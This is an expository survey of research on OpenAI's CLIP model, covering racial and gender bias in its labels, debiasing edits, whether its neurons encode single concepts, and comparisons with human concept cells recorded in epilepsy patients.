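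The choice of probability threshold also affects which associations appear in CLIP's labels. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they counted only labels with a probability of at least 4 percent, "lawmaker" and "legislator" were among the top labels for both men and women. With a threshold of 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a different set of labels from commercial image-recognition services, CLIP assigned labels describing hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men.

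Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, search for a wider range of associations. Their list has 405 words in nine categories, including appearance, occupation and health care. For each word, they retrieve the FairFace photographs that CLIP matches with it and check which groups are overrepresented. This makes a test more likely to catch a bias that researchers didn't expect.

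### From embeddings to answers

A large effect in an association test doesn't necessarily lead to a large effect in a system's answers. In Wolfe and Caliskan's "we" and "they" test, BLIP's embeddings favored White people over Latina/o people with an effect size of 0.65, over Asian people with 0.51, and over Black people with 0.34. But when they showed a question-answering version of BLIP the same photographs and asked "Is this person an American?", the answer was yes for 96.7 percent of White people, 68.5 percent of Black people, 61.1 percent of Latina/o people, and only 2.8 percent of Asian people. Asian people got the fewest yes answers, even though the effect size was largest for Latina/o people. However, the two tests used different versions of BLIP, and the question was more specific than the word lists.

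Associations in CLIP can also influence what a robot does. Hundt and colleagues audited CLIPort, a robot system that uses CLIP, by testing it on terms such as "criminal", "homemaker" and "doctor" with faces from the Chicago Face Database. They found significant bias (cited in Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*).

### Whether more data makes the problem worse

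Birhane and colleagues used the same seven offensive labels, plus "human being", to compare models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. They tested 14 versions of OpenCLIP on the faces in the Chicago Face Database. The models rarely chose an animal label but often chose "criminal". A ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M gave this label to 66 percent of Black people, 52 percent of Latina/o people, 37 percent of White people and 24 percent of Asian people.

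More data had opposite effects on models of different sizes:

| Change in the probability of "criminal" from LAION-400M to LAION-2B | Black men | Latino men |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smaller) | −20% | −47% |
| ViT-L (larger) | +65% | +69% |

This is weak evidence for a general rule about size. ViT-L/14 was the only large design in the test, and its two LAION-400M versions came from consecutive stages of training, so the increase depends on essentially one pair of training runs. The larger dataset also had a looser filter, which kept pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.28 instead of 0.3. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control the batch size or the length of training, and that choosing other labels or models could easily reverse the results. They argue that an unwanted effect that appears under standard settings is still concerning.

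The choice of labels can have a large effect on the results. In an earlier version of this work, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), OpenAI's CLIP gave nearly 87 percent of the faces an offensive label. In OpenAI's test, which used the same seven offensive labels but 14 ordinary ones, the figure was at most about 21 percent. The photographs also differed. A photograph of a person with a neutral expression against a plain background looks a bit like a police photograph, which may have made "criminal" and "suspicious person" more likely for everyone. This wouldn't explain the differences between racial groups, because all the photographs had the same format.

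The two tests also found opposite racial differences. CLIP gave crime-related labels to White people more often than to Black people in OpenAI's test, but less often in the one by Birhane and colleagues. This may be because OpenAI's labels included racial categories. CLIP usually matches non-White faces strongly with such labels, so they would often have scored higher than "criminal". That can't happen when "human being" is the only alternative.

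Other evidence suggests that training on larger datasets makes models' biases more like people's. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the tendency to judge someone's character from their face. The more data a CLIP model was trained on, the more the structure of its biases resembled the structure of human biases.

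### How much comes from the training data

To find out where these associations come from, researchers need to know who appears in the training images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in the dataset. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times their share of the whole dataset (+206 percent). The difference was +51 percent for people who looked Black, +57 percent for men, and −22 percent for people who looked White or East Asian.

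Captions like these could easily produce a neuron that responds to both the Middle East and terrorism. But RN50x4 was trained on OpenAI's data, which may differ from LAION-400M. CLIP also helped select LAION's image-text pairs, so if it already associated Middle Eastern faces with violence, part of the imbalance in LAION could be a result of CLIP's bias rather than its cause.

For gender, Girrbach and colleagues compared the dataset directly with 12 CLIP models trained on it. They took over 2,000 words for social roles and occupations and measured how often each one appeared in captions for pictures of women rather than men, then used the single-phrase association test to measure how strongly CLIP connected each word with women. In one model, the caption frequencies explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation in these associations, depending on which photographs they used.

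The remainder could come from the training process, errors in the software's labels, or indirect associations, for example when two words often appear together and only one of them appears mainly with women. The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* also links bias to the choice of training data.

 

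That 2025 paper also finds that an encoder's bias correlates with its performance on other tasks, so developers who choose a model only by its accuracy may be choosing how biased it is too.

### Removing associations and the side effects

The simplest remedy is to choose better labels, as OpenAI did when it added "child" in its test. This doesn't require changing the model, but every user has to do it for every application, and it doesn't help with searches.

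Another approach is to edit the embeddings. Wolfe and Caliskan cite a 2021 method by Jialu Wang, Yang Liu and Xin Eric Wang that reduces gender bias in image searches by muting the entries of CLIP's image embedding that carry information about gender. More generally, if a direction $g$ of length 1 represents gender, an editor can subtract that part of an embedding $u$:

$$u'=u-(u\cdot g)\,g$$

In an invented example, embeddings have two dimensions, the first representing gender and the second medical work. A photograph of a woman in a white coat is at (0.6, 0.8), and one of a man in the same coat is at (−0.6, 0.8). The caption "nurse" is at (0.3, 0.95), and "doctor" is at (−0.3, 0.95).

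| Dot product | "Doctor" before | "Nurse" before | Both after removing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a woman | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Photo of a man | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

After the edit, the woman is no longer more likely to be labeled a nurse. But the edited embeddings also can't distinguish "a woman in a white coat" from "a man in a white coat", and a user may have a good reason to search for one or the other. In a real model, clothing, hairstyles and settings are also related to gender, so removing one direction may leave some of the bias in place.

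*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) instead edits attention heads in the vision transformer. Its method, Locate-Then-Correct, looks for heads that strongly encode either the class a user wants to recognize or a misleading attribute that often appears with it. It then removes the misleading association from some heads, or uses a projection to strengthen class features in others, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This should do less damage than changing the whole embedding if the chosen heads do little else. That needs checking, because removing the heads that respond to written words made CLIP much worse at reading.

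Switching off a single neuron, such as unit 1257, might make CLIP worse at recognizing gorillas, yet it could still confuse them with dark-skinned people because of other neurons. A useful test would measure gorilla recognition, the remaining confusion, and accuracy on ordinary photographs of people from every group, using several sets of labels.

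## Whether each neuron stands for a single concept

Switching off a neuron such as unit 1257 is a precise edit only if the neuron stands for a single concept, as names like "the Trump neuron" suggest. To find out how often this is true, Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer by hand. They judged 38 (76 percent) interpretable and nine (18 percent) polysemantic, meaning that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, each of which makes sense by itself. They couldn't yet interpret the other three (6 percent).

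They give a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 88 percent for the interpretable share, which matches the standard formula:

$$0.76\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times0.24}{50}}\approx0.76\pm0.12$$

If the sample is typical of RN50x4, between about 1,640 and 2,250 of the model's 2,560 neurons are interpretable. By the same formula, the polysemantic share could be between 7 and 29 percent.

The interval accounts for chance in which neurons were sampled, but not for errors in judging them. The judges were the same researchers who had found and named the neurons, and they don't say what criteria they used to call a neuron interpretable or how often two judges agreed. If a stricter judge had moved five neurons out of the interpretable group, the share would have dropped to 66 percent. The sample also came from a single layer, the one where the researchers had found their best examples.

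### Several facets or several concepts

A neuron can respond to very different images and still have one subject. The Spider-Man neuron's facets include a costume, a drawing and a printed word, all related to the same character. Goh and colleagues also count weaker responses to related things as part of a neuron's subject. For example, a Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a neuron for morning responds to pictures of breakfast.

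Polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat heads and to cars. Feature visualization produced a complete cat head with whiskers in one image and the chrome and corners of a car in another. This ruled out the possibility that the unit was detecting something the two share, such as the slight resemblance between a cat's eyes and headlights, and Goh and colleagues concluded that it responds to either one.

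The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share them. The concepts that share a neuron don't have to be similar. For example, if one neuron responds to cats and cars and another to cats and ships, a cat activates both, a car only the first, and a ship only the second, so two neurons can distinguish three things.

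Many of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to combinations of concepts that don't look arbitrary. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to actors and velociraptors, and a third to Christmas and the word "ass". In each case, the written words share letters. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" because their subjects overlap superficially in one facet but otherwise diverge.

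Goh and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The neuron may have formed early in training, when CLIP could recognize "Phil" but not the rest of the word, and kept responding to both subjects after CLIP's reading improved. CLIP may still confuse the words in some pictures, such as those with very large letters. Or sharing a neuron may be an efficient way to store concepts that already overlap. They also say these neurons may be coincidences. Each concept has many facets, so with thousands of neurons, some unrelated pairs are bound to have something in common.

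It isn't always obvious whether a neuron is conjoined, because the number of concepts counted depends partly on how much the person counting knows about them. Goh and colleagues treat spiders and Spider-Man as one subject because the character's name and costume come from the animal. The Philippines and the name Philip are also connected, since the country is named after the Spanish king Philip II, though few captions would mention it.

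Goh and colleagues report that, in their experience, single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions in the layer's activation space, though they give no figures. This suggests that neurons are not an arbitrary way to divide up the layer.

### What a transformer neuron adds to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues found less support for single-concept neurons in transformer versions of CLIP. They studied each neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution through later attention heads. In ViT-B/32, these effects mattered most for neurons in layers 8 to 10.

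Written out for neuron $n$ and image $I$, their summary of the effect as a single direction $r_n$, built from text embeddings $t_j$, is

$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n,\qquad r_n\approx\sum_j\gamma_j t_j$$

Here $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the image, $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect, and most of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. Replacing the effects of all the neurons in a layer with this approximation hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

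The researchers also found that each neuron matters for fewer than 2 percent of images. Accuracy stayed about the same when they replaced each neuron's effect with its average on most images, as long as they left alone the images where the effect was large. Averaging out the effect on only the 100 images where it was largest caused a significant drop.

A neuron that matters for only a few images and pushes the embedding in one direction can still represent more than one concept, because that direction can lie close to several texts at once. For one neuron in layer 9, the top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most included both cars and boats. When the algorithm chose from full image descriptions instead of single words, it selected ones about a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff.

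Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that neurons correspond to multiple, often unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The concepts in this example may be related, though, since yachts, limousines and pinstriped suits all suggest wealth, and most of the words are vehicles (Cirrus is also a make of small aircraft). The Bullmastiff is harder to fit into either theme. Another neuron in the same layer seems to have a fairly clear subject. Its descriptions mention a lime garnish, candies in glass containers and a melting popsicle, and its top words include "refreshments" and "sour".

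The text lists are weaker evidence of polysemanticity than the images. The researchers needed 128 texts per neuron to get close to the model's original accuracy, but even a neuron with one subject might need a long list if no word describes that subject exactly. The images also have a limitation. They came from ImageNet, which has few politicians, so the top images for a politician's neuron might be unrelated ones that activate it only weakly. The paper prints text lists for eight neurons and doesn't estimate what share of all neurons is polysemantic, so its result can't be compared directly with the 18 percent that Goh and colleagues found.

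### Pairing neurons with attention heads

In convolutional versions of CLIP, the neurons in the last layer also reach the output through attention heads, those of the attention pooling step. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, used this to split each neuron's contribution into parts, one for each head. They worked mainly on RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. Leaving out constant terms, neuron $n$ contributes the following through head $h$:

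$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,w^{n,h}$$

In this formula, $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the head's attention weight on that position, and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector in the embedding space. Adding up the contributions of all the pairs gives the image embedding.

The part in brackets is a single number, so a neuron-head pair can only push the embedding along one line. A whole neuron acts through several heads, so the direction of its total contribution can vary between images. In an invented example, a neuron responds to butterflies and pushes the embedding toward "insect" through one head and toward "clothing" through another. The bracketed sums for the two heads might be 5 and 1 for a butterfly on a leaf, and 1 and 5 for a dress with a butterfly print. The neuron then contributes mostly "insect" to the first image and mostly "clothing"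 to the second, because the heads attend to different parts of each.

To measure how much this matters, Bu and Gandelsman replaced the real contributions with approximations that used only a few directions:

| Directions kept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (original model) | 70.7% |
| One per neuron-head pair | 70.7% |
| One per neuron | 66.9% |
| Two per neuron | 69.0% |
| Four per neuron | 70.0% |

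The perfect score for pairs, though presented as a finding, follows from the formula and would be the same whatever the neurons responded to. The figure for whole neurons is more informative. Accuracy falls by less than four points when each neuron is represented by a single direction, so these directions capture most of what the neurons contribute to classification.

Some pairs seem to have a narrower subject than their neuron. Neuron 624 affects pictures of butterflies in general, and its top words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Paired with head 21, it has the largest effect on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. The pair's top words are less clear, because "butterfly" has by far the largest weight but "grizzlies" comes third, and none of the top three relates to clothing. The researchers picked this pair because it matched the word "butterfly" better than any other pair,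 so it is probably a better example than most.

Bu and Gandelsman acknowledge that pairs remain polysemantic. Among the ten or so images that a pair affects most, one or two may be unrelated to the rest. The formula helps explain this, because every head receives the same activation $z_{i,n}$. If a neuron responds equally to a cat and a car, a head can separate them only by attending less to one of them. When it attends to both, both push the embedding in the same direction $w^{n,h}$. Pairing can therefore separate different uses of a neuron, but it can't undo a mixture already present in the activation.

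The researchers also measured how tightly each component's top ten images cluster in the embedding space, and found tight clusters for far more pairs than neurons. This gives someone looking for a component with a clear subject more to choose from. But there are dozens of times as many pairs as neurons, so the higher count doesn't show that a typical pair is clearer than a typical neuron.

### Tests with people

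In all these studies, the researchers examining the neurons decided for themselves what belonged together. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked other people instead. They tested 767 units from nine models, including a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained as CLIP models, choosing layers at random and then units within them. About 30 online workers saw each unit.

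The workers took the two-choice test described earlier, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images as examples. In the easiest version, the two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. Workers were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60 percent of trials.

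This figure and the 76 percent reported by Goh and colleagues measure different things, although they look close. The test measures whether people can predict a neuron's response, which they can sometimes do even if the neuron doesn't stand for a single concept. For example, someone could do very well on a neuron that responds to cats and cars, since the examples would show both and the new image would contain one or the other.

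In both CLIP models, units in later layers were much easier to interpret than units in earlier ones. This trend was far weaker in the same two architectures trained on ImageNet. Goh and colleagues sampled only CLIP's last convolutional layer, so they probably found a higher share of interpretable neurons than they would have across the whole network. Averaged over layers, the CLIP models were no easier to interpret than the much older GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

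Zimmermann and colleagues then ran a harder version of the task on units from the CLIP ResNet-50 and its ImageNet counterpart. They kept the same examples but took the new images from less extreme parts of each unit's activation range. For instance, a new image might have an activation at the 99th percentile instead of the maximum. Accuracy fell sharply even with this small change, and almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images. The units that were easiest to interpret at the extremes did not necessarily stay easy to interpret.

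Some of this drop would occur even if every neuron responded to a single concept, because the two new images differ less in how strongly they activate the neuron. The drop could also occur because a neuron responds to different concepts at different activation strengths, as the Ghana neuron is known to do. Its strongest activations come from things such as flags, while its medium ones mostly reflect ethnicity, so a worker who saw nine flags would have little reason to pick a portrait.

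Zimmermann and colleagues doubt that such changes explain their result. They found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump for the strongest ones. This isn't conclusive, since activations from two causes can form one smooth curve, particularly when one cause is much rarer. To find out, someone would have to label images across the whole range of activations, as Cammarata did for the Ghana neuron.

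### Scores from a second model

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second model as the judge. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the images that activate a neuron most, crops them to the relevant part and passes them to a model such as CLIP or DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The judge's embeddings of these images, $u_1,\dots,u_N$, provide two scores. One is the clarity score that Liu and colleagues later used to find text heads, which is the average similarity between two of the images. The other measures polysemanticity:

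$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-\cos\Big(\sum_{i\in C_1}u_i,\ \sum_{i\in C_2}u_i\Big)$$

Here a clustering algorithm divides the images into two groups, $C_1$ and $C_2$. The score is high when the groups point in different directions.

Both scores are useful because clarity alone doesn't distinguish a neuron with two distinct subjects from one with a single loose subject. In an invented example, one neuron's top images are two identical cats and two identical cars, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Another neuron's top four images share a vague theme, and any two of them have a similarity of 1/3. Both neurons have a clarity of 1/3, but the first has a polysemanticity score of 1 and the second has a score of 0.5.

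Dreyer and colleagues compared the computed scores with the judgments of more than 200 online participants. To judge polysemanticity, participants looked at a neuron's top 20 image patches and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The correlations between the scores and participants' judgments were above 0.74, which is high enough to compare whole networks, though the score for a particular neuron can still be wrong.

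Among networks trained on ImageNet, ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers, and a narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic neurons than wider networks. The comparison used CLIP to judge these ordinary classifiers, but did not score the neurons in CLIP's own image encoder.

Scoring CLIP's multimodal neurons this way would be difficult. The images that activate the Spider-Man neuron look so different from one another that DINOv2 would probably give the neuron low clarity and high polysemanticity. CLIP might give it better scores, but CLIP learned from captions to associate spiders with Spider-Man, which is the association being tested. The clarity score also penalizes components that detect only one thing if that thing occurs in many settings, as lettering does.

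### Why the studies disagree

Architecture probably explains some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the ReLU step in ResNets makes it easier to connect a high activation with one particular pattern. Vision transformers often use smoother functions that let more signals overlap. RN50x4 has the ReLU step, while the transformers that Gandelsman and colleagues studied do not. But people did about equally well on the two CLIP models in Zimmermann and colleagues' test, and Bu and Gandelsman found mixed neurons in a convolutional CLIP model too.

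The layer and the range of activations matter at least as much. Neurons seem most clearly to stand for a single concept in CLIP's later layers and at their highest activations, which is mostly where Goh and colleagues looked when naming them. Their 76 percent figure is a reasonable estimate for those conditions, but it isn't strong evidence about earlier layers or the weaker activations that make up most of a neuron's activity.

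Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as one concept. Goh and colleagues accept a topic with loose associations, while Gandelsman and colleagues treat cars and boats as two concepts. Under the looser standard, most neurons in the last layer of RN50x4 probably have one main subject. Under a strict standard, where a neuron must not respond to anything else even weakly, even the Trump neuron fails because it also responds to Mike Pence. A concept may also have no neuron at all, as with San Francisco. In a fairer comparison, the same people would judge neurons from both designs by the same written criteria, using images from the whole range of activations.

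Two publications from late 2026 argue that neurons in other networks stand for single concepts more often than researchers had supposed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that grow new branches during training, tracing the idea to the 2021 article on CLIP. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

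The evidence in these two publications comes from language models and, in Cammarata's case, also from retrained versions of InceptionV1, so the percentages don't carry over to CLIP. The idea of branching would be easy to test in CLIP, though, by retraining a model, saving copies during training, and checking whether a neuron like the one for Philadelphia and the Philippines starts out by detecting the letters "Phil".

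## Comparison with concept cells in the human brain

CLIP's multimodal neurons are named after brain cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming new memories. Some of these cells fire when a person sees a photograph of a particular actress, a drawing of her or her written name. Neuroscientists now usually call them concept cells. They resemble units such as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron in what activates them, but they develop differently and have a different function.

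### Recording single cells in patients

Researchers rarely get to record single neurons in a living person. The main exception is in patients with epilepsy that drugs don't control. If other tests can't locate the source of the seizures, surgeons implant thin electrodes and monitor the patient, often for a week or more, to decide whether they can remove the affected tissue. Medical needs alone determine where the electrodes go, but researchers can meanwhile show the patient pictures and record from neurons near the electrode tips.

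*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from neurons in eight patients. Each electrode ended in a bundle of fine wires that picked up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons. Software then sorted the spikes by shape. Spikes it could attribute to one neuron formed a single unit, and spikes from several neurons it couldn't separate formed a multi-unit. Of the 993 units, 650 were multi-units, so a "unit" in these experiments is often a small group of cells. In CLIP, by contrast, researchers can read every neuron's activation exactly.

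The experiment had three steps:

1. In the morning, the patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers chose some of them after asking about the patient's interests.
2. The researchers quickly checked which pictures had made at least one unit respond.
3. Later, the patient saw three to eight different views of each of those subjects, along with other pictures. Each picture appeared six times, for one second at a time. To keep paying attention, the patient pressed a key to say whether it showed a human face.

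A unit counted as responding to a picture if it fired at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and its firing exceeded its usual level by more than five standard deviations. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture. On average, these units responded to 2.8 percent of the pictures they were tested on.

### Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

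One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston by herself and to almost none of the other 80 pictures. It fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of her appeared, compared with 0.02 spikes in the 700 milliseconds beforehand. But it didn't respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt.

A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. These pictures share too few visual features to explain the response.

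A third example suggests that the cells respond to what the patient believes an image shows. A multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

To measure how well a unit separated one subject from everything else, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the area under a ROC curve, which is equivalent to

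$$A=P(r_{\text{subject}}>r_{\text{other}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{subject}}=r_{\text{other}})$$

Here $r_{\text{subject}}$ is the unit's response to a random picture of the subject and $r_{\text{other}}$ is its response to a random picture of something else. A value of 0.5 means the responses don't distinguish the subject from other things, and 1 means that every picture of the subject produced a stronger response than any picture of something else. The Aniston unit scored 1.00 and the Halle Berry unit 0.99. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures and accepted a unit only if the pictures of its subject scored higher than all 99 groups. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, far more than the one or two expected by chance. For 38 of the 51, the subject was a person.

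### Spoken names and new acquaintances

In *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), Quian Quiroga and his colleagues added sound. For each person, they used three pictures, the written name, and the name spoken by a computer. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all five stimuli for Oprah Winfrey. Roy notes in *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013) that it also responded to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, though less strongly.

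Another neuron responded to the footballer Diego Maradona, even when the patient recognized him in a picture that didn't show his face. Such responses can form quickly. Medical Xpress' *Oprah, Luke Skywalker and Maradona* (2009) reports that some neurons responded to Quian Quiroga's own name and photographs, although the patient had known him for only a day or two.

These examples don't show how common such cells are. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) used the same five kinds of stimulus but presented each one 30 times instead of six. They recorded 450 units in six patients and found 35 that responded. Some responded to more than one person, giving 47 unit-person pairs. In 28 percent of these pairs, the unit responded consistently to different pictures of the person and also to their written and spoken name.

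### Why they are not grandmother cells

The idea that one brain cell codes for one person began as a joke in a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. He described a fictional surgeon who removed a patient's memories of his mother by deleting the cell that coded for her, and then went looking for "grandmother cells". Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* recounts the story and reports that Quian Quiroga strongly rejects the term for the cells he found. However, the title of the discoverers' own account in Scientific American, *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, suggests that the term fits.

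The strongest argument against a one-to-one match is that the researchers found the cells at all. An average session in 2005 recorded 47 units. If Aniston had a single cell somewhere among the brain's 86 billion neurons, the chance of recording it would be about one in two billion. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that a familiar concept activates about 0.2 percent of neurons in the medial temporal lobe. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one in 47 is

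$$1-0.998^{47}\approx 0.09$$

With 94 pictures of different subjects, about eight would then activate one of the recorded units.

The same estimate implies that each cell responds to many concepts. If people know roughly 20,000 concepts, as the discoverers assumed in a later calculation, a cell would respond to an average of 0.002 × 20,000 = 40 of them. Most of these would never appear in an experiment. If the concepts were independent, a cell known to respond to one of 94 pictures would have an 83 percent chance of responding to none of the other 93. A cell can therefore seem to respond to only one subject because the patient had time to see only a few dozen others. Researchers can test a CLIP neuron on millions of images, so they can much more easily find unrelated responses like those of polysemantic neurons.

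Much of the dispute over grandmother cells is about how to define the term. Roy argues that they do exist, but uses a looser definition, in which a cell has to represent a complex concept regardless of how it is presented. Many concept cells meet this standard but fail the stricter one that Roy quotes from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, under which a cell codes for one familiar thing and doesn't directly help to represent anything else.

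Because CLIP's neurons have wide associations, Goh and colleagues distinguish them from grandmother cells. They also avoid the term "concept neurons" for fear that it could lead people to read too much into artificial neurons. Their caution is justified because the evidence for CLIP is less systematic than the evidence for the brain. Neuroscientists have published counts of neurons that meet explicit criteria for a response. The evidence that a CLIP neuron responds to a photograph, a drawing and a word comes mostly from selected examples, along with detailed measurements of a few neurons.

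### Which kinds of input activate a cell

Only a minority of the brain cells that respond to a picture of something also respond to its written name, and the proportion varies between studies.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Also responded to the written name |
|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005 | 132 units that responded to a picture | 6% |
| Rey and colleagues, 2020 | 47 pairings of a unit with a person | 38% |
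| Niediek and colleagues, 2026 | 314 units that responded to exactly one picture | 27% |

The 2005 study didn't test names in every session and showed each one only six times, so it may have missed weaker responses that Rey and colleagues could detect. The last row comes from *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026), which reserves the term "concept cell" for the 86 units that responded to both the picture and the name. The share varied by region, from 43 percent in the amygdala to 12 percent in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area that responds strongly to scenes.

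Goh and colleagues report no comparable figure for CLIP. They count interpretable neurons, but a neuron can be interpretable without responding to words. The evidence for this similarity therefore consists of examples from CLIP and counts from the brain.

People and CLIP's image encoder both receive written names as visual input, but the encoder has no counterpart to spoken names or smells because it receives only pixels. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded a neuron in the amygdala that responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana, and the written word. Another, in a brain area that processes smells, responded to liquorice in all three forms and also to the smell of anise, which often flavours liquorice sweets. Neurons in CLIP's image encoder are multimodal only in the sense that they respond to several kinds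 of picture, rather than to several senses as these brain neurons do.

CLIP neurons and human concept cells also differ in the subjects they respond to. Goh and colleagues found dozens of CLIP neurons for emotions, but according to Quanta Magazine, nobody yet knows whether people have concept cells for emotions. In preliminary recordings, the neuroscientist Florian Mormann found a few cells for broad ideas such as government and taxes, and more for concrete subjects such as Jennifer Aniston.

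### Associations and graded responses

Concept cells often respond to things that people associate with the cell's main subject. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to a picture of her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow that didn't include Aniston. Similarly, CLIP's Trump neuron responds to Mike Pence. Both responses probably occur because the two people so often appear together, in episodes the patient has watched or in the captions CLIP was trained on.

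The likeness may not extend to the strength of the responses. In CLIP, Pence activates the Trump neuron less strongly than Trump does. Rey and colleagues reanalysed earlier recordings of human brain cells that each responded to pictures of different people. The strength of a cell's response differed significantly in only 14 percent of the pairs of pictures, so a cell that responded to two people usually did so about equally. But the analysis included a pair only if both pictures passed the threshold for a response, which would have excluded many weak associations.

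In their own experiment, Rey and colleagues found that responses were nearly all-or-none. Most pictures of the right person produced about the same level of firing, and most other stimuli left the cell firing at its usual rate. For 28 of the 35 responsive units, a decoder couldn't identify which of the effective pictures the patient had seen based on the strength of the response. Response strength differed more often between a picture and a name than between two pictures of the same person.

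By contrast, Karkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, found that a cell's firing followed a tuning curve, declining gradually as pictures became less related in meaning to those that had already produced a response. The decline was steepest in the hippocampus. Their software analysed the cell's firing during the experiment and chose new pictures according to this relatedness.

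Both findings can be right. Suppose a cell fires ten spikes for any picture of Aniston, six for Kudrow, two for an actress from another sitcom and none for a footballer. Someone who tested only Aniston and the footballer would see an all-or-none response. Rey and colleagues mainly compared pictures of the same person, while Karkowski and colleagues deliberately looked for closely related concepts.

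If concept cells typically have tuning curves, they are more like CLIP's neurons than the early examples suggested. The Trump neuron's graded response makes this one of the better-measured similarities. However, researchers have studied few CLIP neurons in such detail, and nobody has tested both systems with the same pictures and the same scale of relatedness.

### How sparse the responses are

Most concept cells are silent most of the time, and any one concept activates only a small share of them. A share of 0.2 percent would be about five of the 2,560 neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer. Goh and colleagues' ImageNet probe used an average of about three neurons per class, but it was much less accurate than a good classifier, so CLIP probably spreads many concepts over more than three neurons each.

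Gandelsman and colleagues found a closer parallel in the transformer versions of CLIP, where each neuron had a meaningful effect on the output for fewer than 2 percent of images. That is close to the 2.8 percent of pictures that activated the average responsive unit in the 2005 brain experiment. However, the first figure measures a neuron's influence on the output and the second measures a unit's response, and many of the pictures in the brain experiment were chosen because they had already activated a unit. The figures therefore don't show that the two systems are equally sparse.

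### Timing, learning and memory

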